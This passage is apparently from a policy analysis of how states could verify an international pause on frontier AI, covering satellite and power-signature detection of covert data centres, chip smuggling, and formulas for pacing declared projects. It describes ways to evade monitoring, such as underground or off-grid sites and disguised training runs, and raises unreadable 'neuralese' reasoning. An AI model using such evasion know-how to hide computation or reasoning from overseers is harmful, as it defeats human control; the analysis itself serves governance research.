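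### Looking for buildings and electricity

Inspectors can also search for the facilities where the chips run. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment is often visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how the signs become harder to detect at smaller facilities.

| Facility size (H100e) | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this size worldwide |
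|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, unusual for so small a building | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor units; everything fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

One paper estimates that the smallest data centre satellites can practically detect has a capacity of about 10,000 H100 equivalents. A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below it. This is a single analysis of public images, as the paper points out, and intelligence agencies may do better.

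The last column of the table matters as much as the cooling equipment, because false alarms increase with the number of sites searched. A method that wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites would produce 50 false alarms among 1,000 large data centres and 1,000 among 20,000 smaller ones, and someone would have to check each one. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellites as one method among several.

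All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A government could build underground, and Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that methods for finding underground construction may not be able to distinguish data centres from other structures. The electricity wouldn't have to come from the public grid either. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW, and reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. In the branch of Plan A where China cheats, it puts the covert project under a hydroelectric dam.

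A large project could avoid large buildings by spreading its chips over many small ones. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, warns that data centres below 100 MW are easier to miss and could add up to a significant amount of computing power. But each additional site gives inspectors another chance to discover the project. A project with 500,000 H100e would need 500 sites of 1,000 each. If each site independently had a 1% chance of discovery per year, inspectors would almost certainly find at least one within a year. At 0.1% per site, the chance would be 39%. A project with 10,000 H100e would need only ten such sites, and at 1% per site the chance would be about 10%.

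At least for large operations, this supports the claim in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that an evader is highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. But finding one site would not necessarily reveal the others, and a government might falsely blame it on a rogue company.

A covert team might not need a secret building, because it could train a forbidden model inside a declared data centre that is permitted only to run finished models for customers. Training and ordinary use draw power in different patterns, which monitors can measure from outside the chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the best disguise escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day of monitoring, but it needed 93% more computing power to produce an equally good model. A team using it would therefore lose about half its effective computing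 power and would probably still be caught. Longer training gives the monitors more data, although a disguise that works on the first day may well keep working.

### How far inspections and intelligence reach

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the most thorough study of verification, by Harack, Trager and colleagues and led from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Devices attached to network equipment might be ready after several months of focused work. The report deliberately makes the problem harder by assuming that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also identifies computing power as one of the most promising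 things to verify.

But most of this optimism is about sites that inspectors can enter. To catch undeclared sites, Harack and colleagues rely heavily on methods that don't require other states' cooperation, such as satellite surveillance and espionage, which they call crucial for limiting false or incomplete declarations. They also warn that all verification tools are imperfect, and quote George Shultz, the American secretary of state, who told the Senate in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Shultz was defending a missile treaty that he thought was verifiable enough.

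Outsiders can't easily judge how well intelligence agencies would detect covert projects. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing power unilaterally and collect more intelligence on foreign AI development, which suggests that they lack at least some of the necessary capability.

Researchers may be easier to track than chips. MIRI's researcher guesses that if the 500 most important AI researchers stopped working on frontier systems, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. An agreement could keep track of such a small group and place auditors in AI companies, much as American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The simultaneous disappearance of several leading scientists from public life would itself be a warning sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed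 that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

This method will lose much of its value if AI systems take over the research. A covert team could then consist of a few dozen trusted people and many copies of a model. MIRI's researcher accepts that this would make verification harder, which is one reason he wants an agreement soon.

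A smaller staff also means fewer potential whistleblowers. An agreement could offer them rewards and asylum, but whistleblower programmes in other fields have sometimes started slowly, possibly because few people knew about them. A defender of Plan A expects that by 2040, reliable lie detectors and monitoring that protects secrets could make the parties very confident that no covert project existed. He thinks inspectors would very likely find a project with 500,000 H100e even without these tools, but he is less sure of that. Nobody has yet built a lie detector good enough for this, so lie detectors should add little to the estimated detection rate for now.

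### What chip smuggling shows about visibility

Chip smuggling provides a rare chance to check how much hidden hardware outsiders notice. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions throughout. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected indictments and press investigations, which alleged the smuggling of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. It estimates that the true total was about 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

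If the middle estimate is right, a little under half of the smuggled hardware left some public trace, compared with less than a fifth at the top of the range and nearly all of it at the bottom. China could hide several hundred thousand H100e from a count based on public evidence, which is enough for a covert project like the one in Plan A's scenario. Most of these chips probably went to ordinary companies, but the United States would struggle to list them if China left them out of its declaration.

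The study's estimate depends on Epoch AI's assumption about what share of smuggling ever comes to light. It used 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It then checked the result against the black market in China by multiplying the estimated number of sellers by their estimated sales. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. These are reasonably close, but both methods depend on investigative journalism and may count some of the same chips.

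The visible total also depends heavily on which cases happen to be noticed. Two cases account for about 250,000 H100e of it. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Without these two cases, public evidence would have pointed to only about 30,000 H100e. Investigators who catch a regular smuggler often uncover years of earlier shipments, which improves the count but comes late for a party that has to set this year's pace.

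Other studies add less confirmation than one would expect from their number. CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 169,000. But Epoch AI modelled its black-market calculation on the one from CNAS, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

In September, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, published new evidence. It found Chinese government records showing that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also examined the owners of Megaspeed, who may have ties to China. Epoch AI's count already includes Megaspeed, so adding it as a new case would count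 it twice.

C4ADS believes that its findings "almost certainly understate" the number of diverted chips, and the comparison with Epoch AI supports this. The purchases and shipments C4ADS documented total about $15 million, while the Supermicro case alone involves $2.5 billion. Searches of official records can prove that a smuggling route exists, but they are a poor guide to how much passes through it.

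A government's covert project might be even harder to detect than chip smuggling. Smugglers have to advertise to find customers, and since selling the chips isn't illegal inside China, reporters could talk to the sellers. A government that hides its own chips needs no customers and can punish anyone who talks. On the other hand, an agreement would give inspectors access to factories and sales records that journalists never had. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

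### A programme missed and a programme imagined

Governments have made serious mistakes in arms control both by missing covert programmes and by suspecting ones that did not exist. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and possessing biological weapons but had no inspectors. Soon afterwards, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make vaccines and other medical products.

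Western governments received a warning in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a leak from the facility, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

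The programme had thus kept its scale secret for about 16 years. With a 30% chance of detection each year, a project would stay secret that long only about once in 300 times, so the real rate was almost certainly much lower. The case also suggests caution about relying on whistleblowers. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, and if one in 10,000 had informed the West each year, a workforce of 30,000 would have produced about three informants annually. But few employees knew the whole programme, fewer could travel, and the penalties for talking were severe. A closed state can clearly keep a very large programme secret, although an AI agreement with inspectors should do better at detection than a treaty without them.

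The United States and Britain made the opposite mistake about Iraq. Their governments claimed in 2002 that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones, and they invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

The initial suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden its biological programme from UN inspectors until 1995. But analysts mishandled the evidence that followed. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. Other sources seemed to confirm his story, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of them a fabricator. In the earlier example, an analyst who mistakes a repeated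 alarm for an independent one estimates a probability of 94% when the evidence supports only 57%.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections without finding an active weapons programme. Many officials took this as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its weapons. Concealment could explain why the inspectors found nothing, but their failure to find weapons couldn't make it more likely that Iraq had them. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons and thought the inspections had a 70% chance of finding any that existed. After the inspectors found nothing, the analyst's estimate should have fallen to 73%, or to 47% if the inspections had a 90% chance of success.

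Iraq's government secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it could not later show what had happened to them. Other governments treated the missing material as a hidden arsenal. The same problem could arise under an AI agreement if a country scraps its old chips without letting inspectors watch.

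## Choosing a pace from the estimates

State A now has rough estimates of how fast a covert project in B could advance and how likely B is to have one. It still has to use them to choose a pace for the declared projects. One approach is a margin rule, under which A chooses a pace such that a covert project would always need at least a set number of years to overtake the declared ones. Another is an expected-loss rule, under which A assigns a loss to going too fast and another to going too slowly, then chooses the pace with the smallest expected total. The inputs in the examples below are illustrative.

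### Keeping a minimum margin

Let L be the lead of the declared projects, h the pace of the covert project and g the pace of the declared projects. The covert project closes the gap by h − g each year, so the number of years it needs to overtake is

T = L ÷ (h − g)

If the declared pace g is at least as large as the covert project's pace h, the covert project never overtakes the parties. Suppose the lead is one unit and the covert project advances 0.6 units a year. A declared pace of 0.4 then gives the parties 5 years before they are overtaken, 0.5 gives them 10, and 0.55 gives them 20. A party that wants a margin of T years can calculate the required pace as g = h − L ÷ T, where L is the lead. For ten years, that is 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5.

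The minimum margin should be long enough for something useful to happen, such as inspectors finding the project. If they have a 30% chance of finding it each year, they have an 83% chance of finding it within five years and a 97% chance within ten. If the yearly chance is 5%, they have only a 40% chance within ten years. The margin therefore needs to be longer when inspections are poor, which means a faster pace.

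The longest margins are also the least reliable. If the covert project actually advances at 0.7 units a year, the 20-year margin shrinks to less than 7 years and the 5-year margin to 3.3. Nobody can estimate h to within a tenth of a unit, so A shouldn't put much trust in a 20-year margin. A theft of model weights would immediately reduce L to zero.

Assuming constant speeds is also a simplification. In Plan A's no-deal scenario, AI goes from the level of top human experts to superintelligence in only two months. A covert project 14 times slower would take a little over two years to do the same, and one 62 times slower would take about ten. A margin that looks comfortable while systems are weak could disappear quickly as they approach superintelligence.

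Leakage complicates the rule because h then depends on g. If the covert project gains h₀ a year by itself and can use a share λ (lambda) of the declared projects' progress, its pace is h₀ + λg, and the pace that gives a margin of T years is

g = (h₀ − L ÷ T) ÷ (1 − λ)

With h₀ at 0.4, a lead of one unit and a ten-year margin, A needs a pace of 0.3 if nothing leaks and 0.48 if 38% does. The required pace is higher with leaks because part of A's effort helps its rival, but the rule doesn't account for the downsides of going faster.

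For the covert project with 500,000 H100e, this hardly matters. Its pace is 0.016 units a year if it is 62 times slower, or 0.07 if it is 14 times slower. Even with 38% leakage, the declared projects need a pace of only 0.03 to 0.12 to stay ahead of it permanently. If the covert project had three times as many chips and the faster of those speeds, the declared projects would need a pace of about 0.28.

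### Weighing both dangers

The expected-loss rule includes the probability that a covert project exists, which the margin rule leaves out. Let p be that probability, and let g run from 0, a standstill, to 1, the old pace. The rule chooses the g that minimises

0.2g² + 0.3p[1 − (1 − λ)g] + 0.3pλg

The result can be read as a rough probability of catastrophe. The term 0.2g² is the danger from the declared projects, which is 20% at the old pace. Because g is squared, doubling the pace quadruples this danger.

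The term 0.3p[1 − (1 − λ)g] is the risk that a covert project takes the lead. With no progress (g = 0), the risk is 30% if a covert project certainly exists, and proportionally less if one is less likely. A faster pace reduces the risk, but only the progress that doesn't leak, (1 − λ)g, adds to the lead.

The term 0.3pλg covers the harm that leaked progress does even if the covert project stays behind. Leaks give more capable systems to a team that no outsider supervises, and the team could lose control of them or use them as weapons.

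Collecting the terms gives 0.2g² + 0.3p − 0.3p(1 − 2λ)g. The slope of this curve is 0.4g − 0.3p(1 − 2λ), and the curve is lowest where the slope is zero:

g = 0.75p(1 − 2λ)

If p is 0.4 and there is no leakage, the best pace is 0.30. The table uses the leakage estimates of 7% for algorithmic security, 24% for filtered transparency and 38% for total research transparency.

| Leakage | Best pace, p = 0.1 | Best pace, p = 0.4 | Best pace, p = 0.9 |
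|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 7% | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 24% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 38% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 50% leakage, each unit of declared progress adds half a unit to the lead and gives half a unit to the covert project. The two effects have equal weight in the formula, so they cancel, and scaling no longer helps. Above 50%, scaling does harm, and the best pace stays at zero.

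Leakage therefore leads A to speed up under the margin rule, to make up for what it loses, but to slow down under the expected-loss rule, because speed now has less benefit relative to its risk. Slowing down makes more sense unless A has a strong reason to think that being overtaken would be far worse than anything its own projects could do.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The factor of 0.75 comes from dividing 0.3 by twice 0.2, and nobody has measured either number. If the declared projects were half as dangerous as assumed, the best pace would double.

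The best pace also depends heavily on whether leakage is counted twice. If a covert project is harmless as long as it stays behind, the last term disappears and the best pace becomes 0.75p(1 − λ). With p at 0.4 and 38% leakage, that is 0.19 instead of 0.07. Someone who thinks superintelligence is dangerous mainly because its builders may lose control of it should keep the term, since a project in second place can lose control too.

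The squared term has the largest effect. Because of it, declared projects running at a tenth of the old pace add only 0.2 percentage points of danger. If their danger instead rose in proportion to the pace, as 0.2g, the best pace would be a standstill whenever p(1 − 2λ) was below two-thirds and full speed whenever it was above. Without leakage, A would go from a standstill to the old pace as p passed 67%. The gradual adjustments in the table therefore depend on the shape of the danger curve, and a party that doubts that shape should also doubt the adjustments.

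The formula leaves out any harm from delay. Scott Alexander ranked deal breakdown above covert projects among the dangers of going too slowly, and one of the plan's authors agrees. That author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the declared projects, or comes close enough to force the parties to act, at about 20%. He adopts a colleague's estimate of a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or badly degrades in its first ten years. He thinks the world would fare slightly better after a breakdown than after a covert project got ahead, by a factor of about 1.3, but this difference is too small to offset the higher probability of a breakdown.

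A simple way to include this is to add a penalty of five percentage points at a standstill, which shrinks steadily to zero as the pace rises to the old one. This raises the best pace by 0.125 whatever p is. With p at 0.4 and 38% leakage, the best pace rises from 0.07 to about 0.20, so most of the reason for going faster than a standstill would be unrelated to covert projects.

Small errors in the pace add little danger. With p at 0.4 and 38% leakage, the original formula gives a total danger of 12.0% at a standstill, 11.9% at the best pace, 12.9% at a pace of 0.30, and 29% at the old pace. Cutting leakage to 7% and choosing the best pace for that level would lower the danger to 10.7%. By these estimates, A gains more from reducing leakage than from fine-tuning its pace.

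### When suspicion should leave the pace alone

Under the formula, the pace rises steadily with p. But p covers every covert project, from a few racks in a warehouse to a national programme, and changing the pace makes a useful difference to only some of them.

Suppose the parties would advance at 0.2 units a year if nobody suspected a covert project, and the fastest pace they consider safe is 0.4 units a year. They have a lead of one unit and want a margin of at least ten years.

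| Covert pace | Years to overtake if declared pace is 0.2 | Years to overtake if declared pace is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never | Never |
| 0.3 | 10 | Never |
| 0.4 | 5 | Never |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 2 |

A covert project that advances at less than 0.3 units a year is too slow to affect the choice of pace, because the ordinary pace already gives the parties their ten years. If it advances at more than 0.5 units a year, even the fastest safe pace gives them less than ten years. That pace might gain them an extra year or so, which is worth something, but their own projects would have to move twice as fast, and they would still need another way to deal with the threat.

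Only the probability of a project between these limits should therefore affect the pace. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B has a covert project: 25% for one slower than 0.3, 10% for one between 0.3 and 0.5, and 5% for one faster than 0.5. Only the 10% is a reason to speed up. If new evidence raises the total to 60% by making a project slower than 0.3 more likely, A should investigate but keep the same pace.

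According to the estimates for diverted chips, most plausible covert projects fall below the lower limit. A party that accepts those estimates would change its pace much less often than its suspicions changed.

### Why safety evidence has to cap the pace

Both rules can give a speed at which the declared projects are the greater danger. If A were certain that B had a covert project and nothing leaked, the expected-loss rule would give a pace of 0.75, three-quarters of the speed that made an agreement seem necessary. But A can't learn from evidence about B's hidden chips whether its own next system will do what people intend. If A doesn't know how to control that system and finishes first, A causes the disaster instead of B.

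The permitted pace should therefore be whichever is lower, the pace that the rule recommends or the pace that the safety evidence supports.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how such a limit might work inside a single large project. The project would define risk thresholds at which development must halt, and both the technical staff and the leadership could call an emergency pause. To pass each formal checkpoint, developers would have to present an affirmative safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next stage is safe enough. A board with binding authority would oversee the process. An international agreement could use the same checkpoints for each increase in the capability ceiling.

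Checkpoints limit the average pace even if nobody sets a pace directly. If each stage raises capability by half a unit, and developers need two years to build and test the safety case for it, the declared projects can't advance by more than a quarter of a unit a year on average. A can shorten that time by spending more on safety research, but becoming more suspicious of B doesn't shorten it.

A reasonable objection to a strict cap is that if a reckless covert project is about to build a dangerous system anyway, letting a moderately reckless declared project go first might be the lesser evil. Suppose the next step carries a 30% chance of catastrophe if the declared projects take it now, and a 60% chance if a covert project takes it first. Waiting is then worse only if the chance that a covert project exists and gets there first is above 50%. After an alarm that raises p, the chance that a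 covert project exists, to 57%, A would have to be about 88% sure that the project, if it exists, would get there first for waiting to be the worse choice.

This could happen in principle, but A would be relying on its estimate of a hidden rival, its least reliable number, to justify a risk it can measure much better. Anyone who wanted to go faster for other reasons would also have an incentive to exaggerate the threat. A firm cap seems wise for the same reason that people write down limits before an emergency.

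How well the cap works depends on the people who judge the safety cases. Plan A's greatest concern is a harmful AI design that gets past every safeguard, and it ranks poor regulation as a bigger concern than covert projects. This is the main reason it gives for publishing research despite the leakage. If the research were secret, a small group of officials would have to rely on company employees with a conflict of interest, whereas outside experts could find flaws in a published safety case. The expected-loss formula counts openness only as leakage, so it will always favour secrecy and shouldn't by itself decide whether to publish.

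Safety isn't the only reason for a cap. A paid consultant to the project, who remains critical of the scenario, points out that it describes "five centuries in five years" of scientific progress. He doubts that anyone wants so much change so quickly. He advised removing every date after the deal begins, because the right pace will depend on how alignment research goes and what citizens vote for.

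### The schedule in Plan A

Plan A's pace depends on both schedules and conditions. The United States and China negotiate a capabilities schedule, deciding which capabilities are too dangerous and when some risk is worth accepting. They resume training in January 2030 because by then they are confident that they can prevent the theft of model weights. According to the AI Futures Project, they could otherwise stay paused until they were confident, but the plan needs them to agree eventually on whether theft is possible.

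*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a Forethought essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, quotes growth rates for computing power from a supplement to the plan. The world's stock of AI chips grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, then by 26% to 100% a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040.

None of these rules uses the probability of a covert project as an input. The parties scale quickly at first, then slowly, and stop in the mid-2030s until alignment research succeeds.

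The AI Futures Project's scenario, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, can be roughly compared with the formula. A reader of the scenario concluded that the parties pause about one year's work short of superintelligence. If so, they spread one unit of progress over ten years, an average pace of 0.1. With 38% leakage, the expected-loss rule gives a pace that high only if p is about 56%. At a p of 20%, it gives about 0.04. The AI Futures Project thinks that neither side may attempt a significant covert project, so worry about covert projects can't explain most of its pace. It chose a faster pace because it expects the agreement to weaken and wants better AI systems to help with safety research.

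### Scaling by compute or by algorithms

The declared projects can reach the same capability with more chips or with better algorithms. Plan A proposes getting most of the improvement from chips, because algorithms leak much more easily.

In the formula, the share of progress that comes from algorithms and data affects the best pace through leakage. Cutting that share from a half to a quarter lowers the leakage from open research from 38% to 24%. At a p of 0.4, this raises the best pace from 0.07 to about 0.16, so the parties could go twice as fast without changing their view of the risk.

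More chips also let the parties accept a "safety tax", the efficiency lost by using a safer method. Today's models do much of their reasoning in readable text, known as a chain of thought, which people can check for signs of trouble. Developers might get more capability from the same hardware if models reasoned in internal numbers that humans can't read, which researchers call neuralese. Under an agreement, the parties could ban neuralese and make up the lost capability with extra chips. A company in a race can't easily do this, because its rivals would use the more efficient method.

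Davidson argues that all this extra hardware would make an intelligence explosion faster if one started. The supplement's figures imply that the world would have about 100 times more computing power in 2033 than in 2030, and about 10,000 times more by 2040. He uses an estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down, the explosion would therefore be 25 times faster in 2033 than without Plan A, and about 600 times faster in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

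The AI Futures Project's own best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute makes the intelligence explosion six times faster. At that rate, it would be 36 times faster in 2033 and about 1,300 times faster in 2040. Such large extrapolations are very uncertain, but even a 25-fold speed-up would leave governments almost no time to respond.

Davidson also points out that banned algorithms would accumulate. Under Plan A, companies publish their discoveries and the parties then decide which are too dangerous to use. A government that abandoned the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once. A growing number of countries and companies would also have enough hardware to try using them.

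How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If you think an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one is only slightly worse. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, building 10,000 times more chips could create the danger.

The proposed answer is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. In Forethought's account, the chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other side to keep running.

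Davidson doubts that this would work. Inspectors might need days to notice a violation, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over. Even if China noticed in time, it would have to choose between joining the race and destroying both countries' data centres, along with chip factories and robots. Under nuclear deterrence, countries avoid attacking because they fear retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage them from destroying the chips, which the plan needs them to be willing to do.

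One of his suggested fixes is to let highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but it would make false alarms far more dangerous, and there is a fair chance of at least one in a decade. A false alarm that would lead to an angry phone call if humans had to approve the destruction could instead destroy much of the world's computing industry before anyone had checked.

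His alternative is to freeze the construction of chips and raise capability slowly through software. That would leave much less hardware that could fuel a rapid advance, so the parties could pause again more easily. He accepts that software scaling is probably less safe for alignment, since developers would turn to methods such as neuralese sooner. He also accepts that software leaks. The declared projects could reduce leaks with better security. They could also favour algorithms that work only at large scale, or design software and hardware together so that the software runs badly on anyone else's chips.

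Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall, but he would start with software because the parties could change course more easily. They could add chips later if software scaling looked too dangerous. If they started with chips and then found they couldn't verify the deal or destroy data centres quickly, they would have to persuade people to give up enormously valuable hardware.

This is a good argument, but it leaves out that leaked algorithms are just as hard to take back. If a covert project spends five years collecting the declared projects' best methods, a later switch to compute scaling won't take them away.

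Software scaling also fits badly with open research. If nearly all progress came from algorithms and data, total research transparency would leak about 67% of it, and the best choice under the expected-loss rule would be a standstill. At a p of 0.4, the best pace would be only 0.02 under filtered transparency, which would leak 47%, and about 0.22 under algorithmic security, which would leak 14%. A party that chose software scaling would need to keep its research secret, and so would lose the outside scrutiny that Plan A emphasizes.

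Scaling by compute helps against covert projects but makes a breakdown more dangerous. One author's estimates make the choice harder, since he puts the risk of covert projects at 20% and the risk of a breakdown at 50%. Compute scaling can still be right if the safety tax is valuable enough or if data centres can be reliably destroyed. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, seems to support building more data centres only if three conditions all hold: covert projects are a serious concern, verification works, and mutually assured compute destruction works.

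A version of Plan A that limits chips and lets algorithms improve would be easier to enforce, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. One supporter guesses that heavily restricting the chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. It would remove most of the computing power that could fuel rapid AI progress, but a covert project's small stock of chips would then be a larger share of the total, and each published discovery would help it more.

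### Using AI systems for safety research

A slow pace is valuable only if people use the time well. One of Plan A's authors thinks that making superintelligence reasonably safe may require hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. No agreement will last that long, but many fast, capable AI systems might do the work within a decade. The parties would have to build those systems first, so they would have a reason to advance even if A knew that B had no covert project.

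He also argues that researchers need to study the right kind of system. Most of today's leading models use the transformer architecture, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. If the world had paused before then to study AI safety, much of the work might have been useless for later systems. He thinks a five-year slowdown with good research on relevant systems could reduce the risk more than a ten-year pause at a low level of capability.

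The parties would be relying on AI systems to solve alignment before they knew whether those systems were aligned. Researchers can check some of the work, for instance by testing whether a proposed technique detects a flaw they planted in a model. A long theoretical argument that no human fully understands would be much harder to check. The safety cap also applies to these systems, so the parties may have to stop before AI reaches the level where it would be most useful to them.

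Openness also gives companies less reason to invest in inventing safety techniques, since rivals could copy them. The authors propose large subsidies for this research. They also suggest rewarding a company that develops a safety technique by letting it deploy more capable models than its rivals for a limited time, although regulators would have to make sure that the technique works.

The same author has given his personal estimates of the chance of a great future under three policies.

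| Policy | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A and is well run | 95% |
| Ten-year uniform slowdown with harsh compute caps and no exception for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

These estimates are one person's judgements about a plan he helped to write, and they aren't based on a model or data. Still, his estimates for the two slowdowns differ by 45 percentage points, while those for the uniform slowdown and no slowdown differ by 30. He thinks how the parties use the decade matters more than whether they get it. He believes a slowdown that comes too early or is badly governed could even do harm, because it would use up political support and the lead over other actors, and leave more chips in the world for the race that followed.

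The 95% estimate for Plan A assumes that the parties run the plan well for the full ten years. If half of all such agreements broke down, and a breakdown returned the chance of a great future to 20%, the same as in a world without a slowdown, the average chance would fall to about 58% for Plan A and 35% for the uniform slowdown. Halving the risk of breakdown would then add about 19 percentage points to Plan A's average. The 20% figure may be too low if a breakdown comes late, after years of useful safety research, or too high if the dry tinder is as dangerous as Davidson fears.

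## Responding to new evidence, and what earlier treaties did

The right pace may change as estimates of covert projects change. An informant might report a hidden data centre, or researchers might publish a method that makes hidden chips more useful. In the Plan A scenario, companies find a promising route to AI systems that learn on the job from small amounts of data, and because all research is public, everyone hears about it. The AI Futures Project writes that this would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. A has no new evidence about whether B is cheating, but if B has a covert project, it can now move faster.

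A could respond by asking for a faster declared pace, but that works slowly if each new stage needs a two-year safety case, and it is hard to reverse. Even a fairly good alarm can be wrong 43% of the time, so A should start with steps that work within days and that it can reverse if B turns out to be innocent.

### Six possible responses

| Step | Evidence that could justify it | Main cost | How to undo it |
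|---|---|---|---|
| Private consultation | A gap in chip records, or one weak alarm | B learns what A has noticed | Drop the matter; B keeps the information |
| Inspection on demand | An alarm that points to a particular site | Inspectors may see B's legitimate secrets | Close the case and record the result |
| Tighter security | Signs of theft, or any rise in the danger from covert projects | Outsiders see less of the safety research | Publish the withheld research later |
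| Joint rise in the capability ceiling | A project that would overtake the declared ones at the present pace, but not at a faster pace that is still safe | More danger from the declared projects | Lower the ceiling and lock away the new models; the knowledge remains |
| Unilateral scaling | The same, when B blocks both inspection and a joint rise | B will probably scale too | Both sides have to return to the old ceiling |
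| Withdrawal | A large project that B refuses to stop | A loses its right to inspect B | Negotiate a new agreement |

Consultation takes little effort and sometimes settles the matter. B may have an innocent explanation, or it may discover that one of its own companies is breaking the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's proposal for halting AI development, contains a draft treaty that covers such discoveries. A government that finds a forbidden training run on its territory must report and halt it, and the run can resume only if the treaty's technical body approves. This rule also lets a guilty government end a project without admitting that it ordered it. But asking B about the evidence could prompt it to start hiding a violation, so A should have the site under observation first.

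Tighter security is the only step that slows a covert project. Moving from total research transparency to filtered transparency, for instance, would leave the project less research to borrow. Tighter security also helps if no covert project exists yet, because it makes starting one less attractive. But under filtered transparency, the public would also see much less of the safety research. A milder version would delay the publication of new algorithms for a few months while inspectors follow up an alarm.

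A joint rise keeps A and B level, unlike unilateral scaling. Both approaches work only against a project in the middle range of speeds. Neither can be fully reversed, because engineers who have built a more capable system still know how they did it. The parties could limit the damage by having every rise expire on a set date unless both renew it.

If A suspects B of running a covert project and withdraws from the agreement, A loses its inspectors in B just when it most wants to know what B is doing. B also becomes free to use its declared data centres, which hold nearly all its chips, to race ahead in AI development. Withdrawal therefore makes sense only if B's covert project is already so dangerous that the limits on everything else no longer matter.

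Governments should work out these steps before they need them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that a national AI project have a geopolitics division with detailed response plans for crises such as model weight theft and an adversary's AGI development.

### Why suspected theft may call for a pause

If B's covert project has stolen the weights of the best declared model, the declared projects have lost their lead. Quickly training a better model may not win it back if A doesn't know how the thief got in, because the thief can probably get in again and steal the new model too. A's effort would then have helped its rival.

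Through its own research, the covert project with 500,000 H100e gains between 0.016 and 0.07 units a year, so it would gain at most 0.035 units during a six-month pause. If the declared projects instead trained a model half a unit better and the covert project got it through theft, it would gain in a day what would otherwise take between 7 and 31 years. A stolen model could also speed up the project's own research, so it may progress faster than these estimates, though it would still have very few chips.

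The pause should last until security staff have found the thief's route and closed it. If the thief was a single employee who has since fled, they may do this within weeks. The declared projects can then rebuild their lead at a modest pace, because any pace above 0.07 units a year is faster than the thief's. A long pause is much riskier if the covert project is fast. At half a unit a year, it would be a quarter of a unit ahead after six months.

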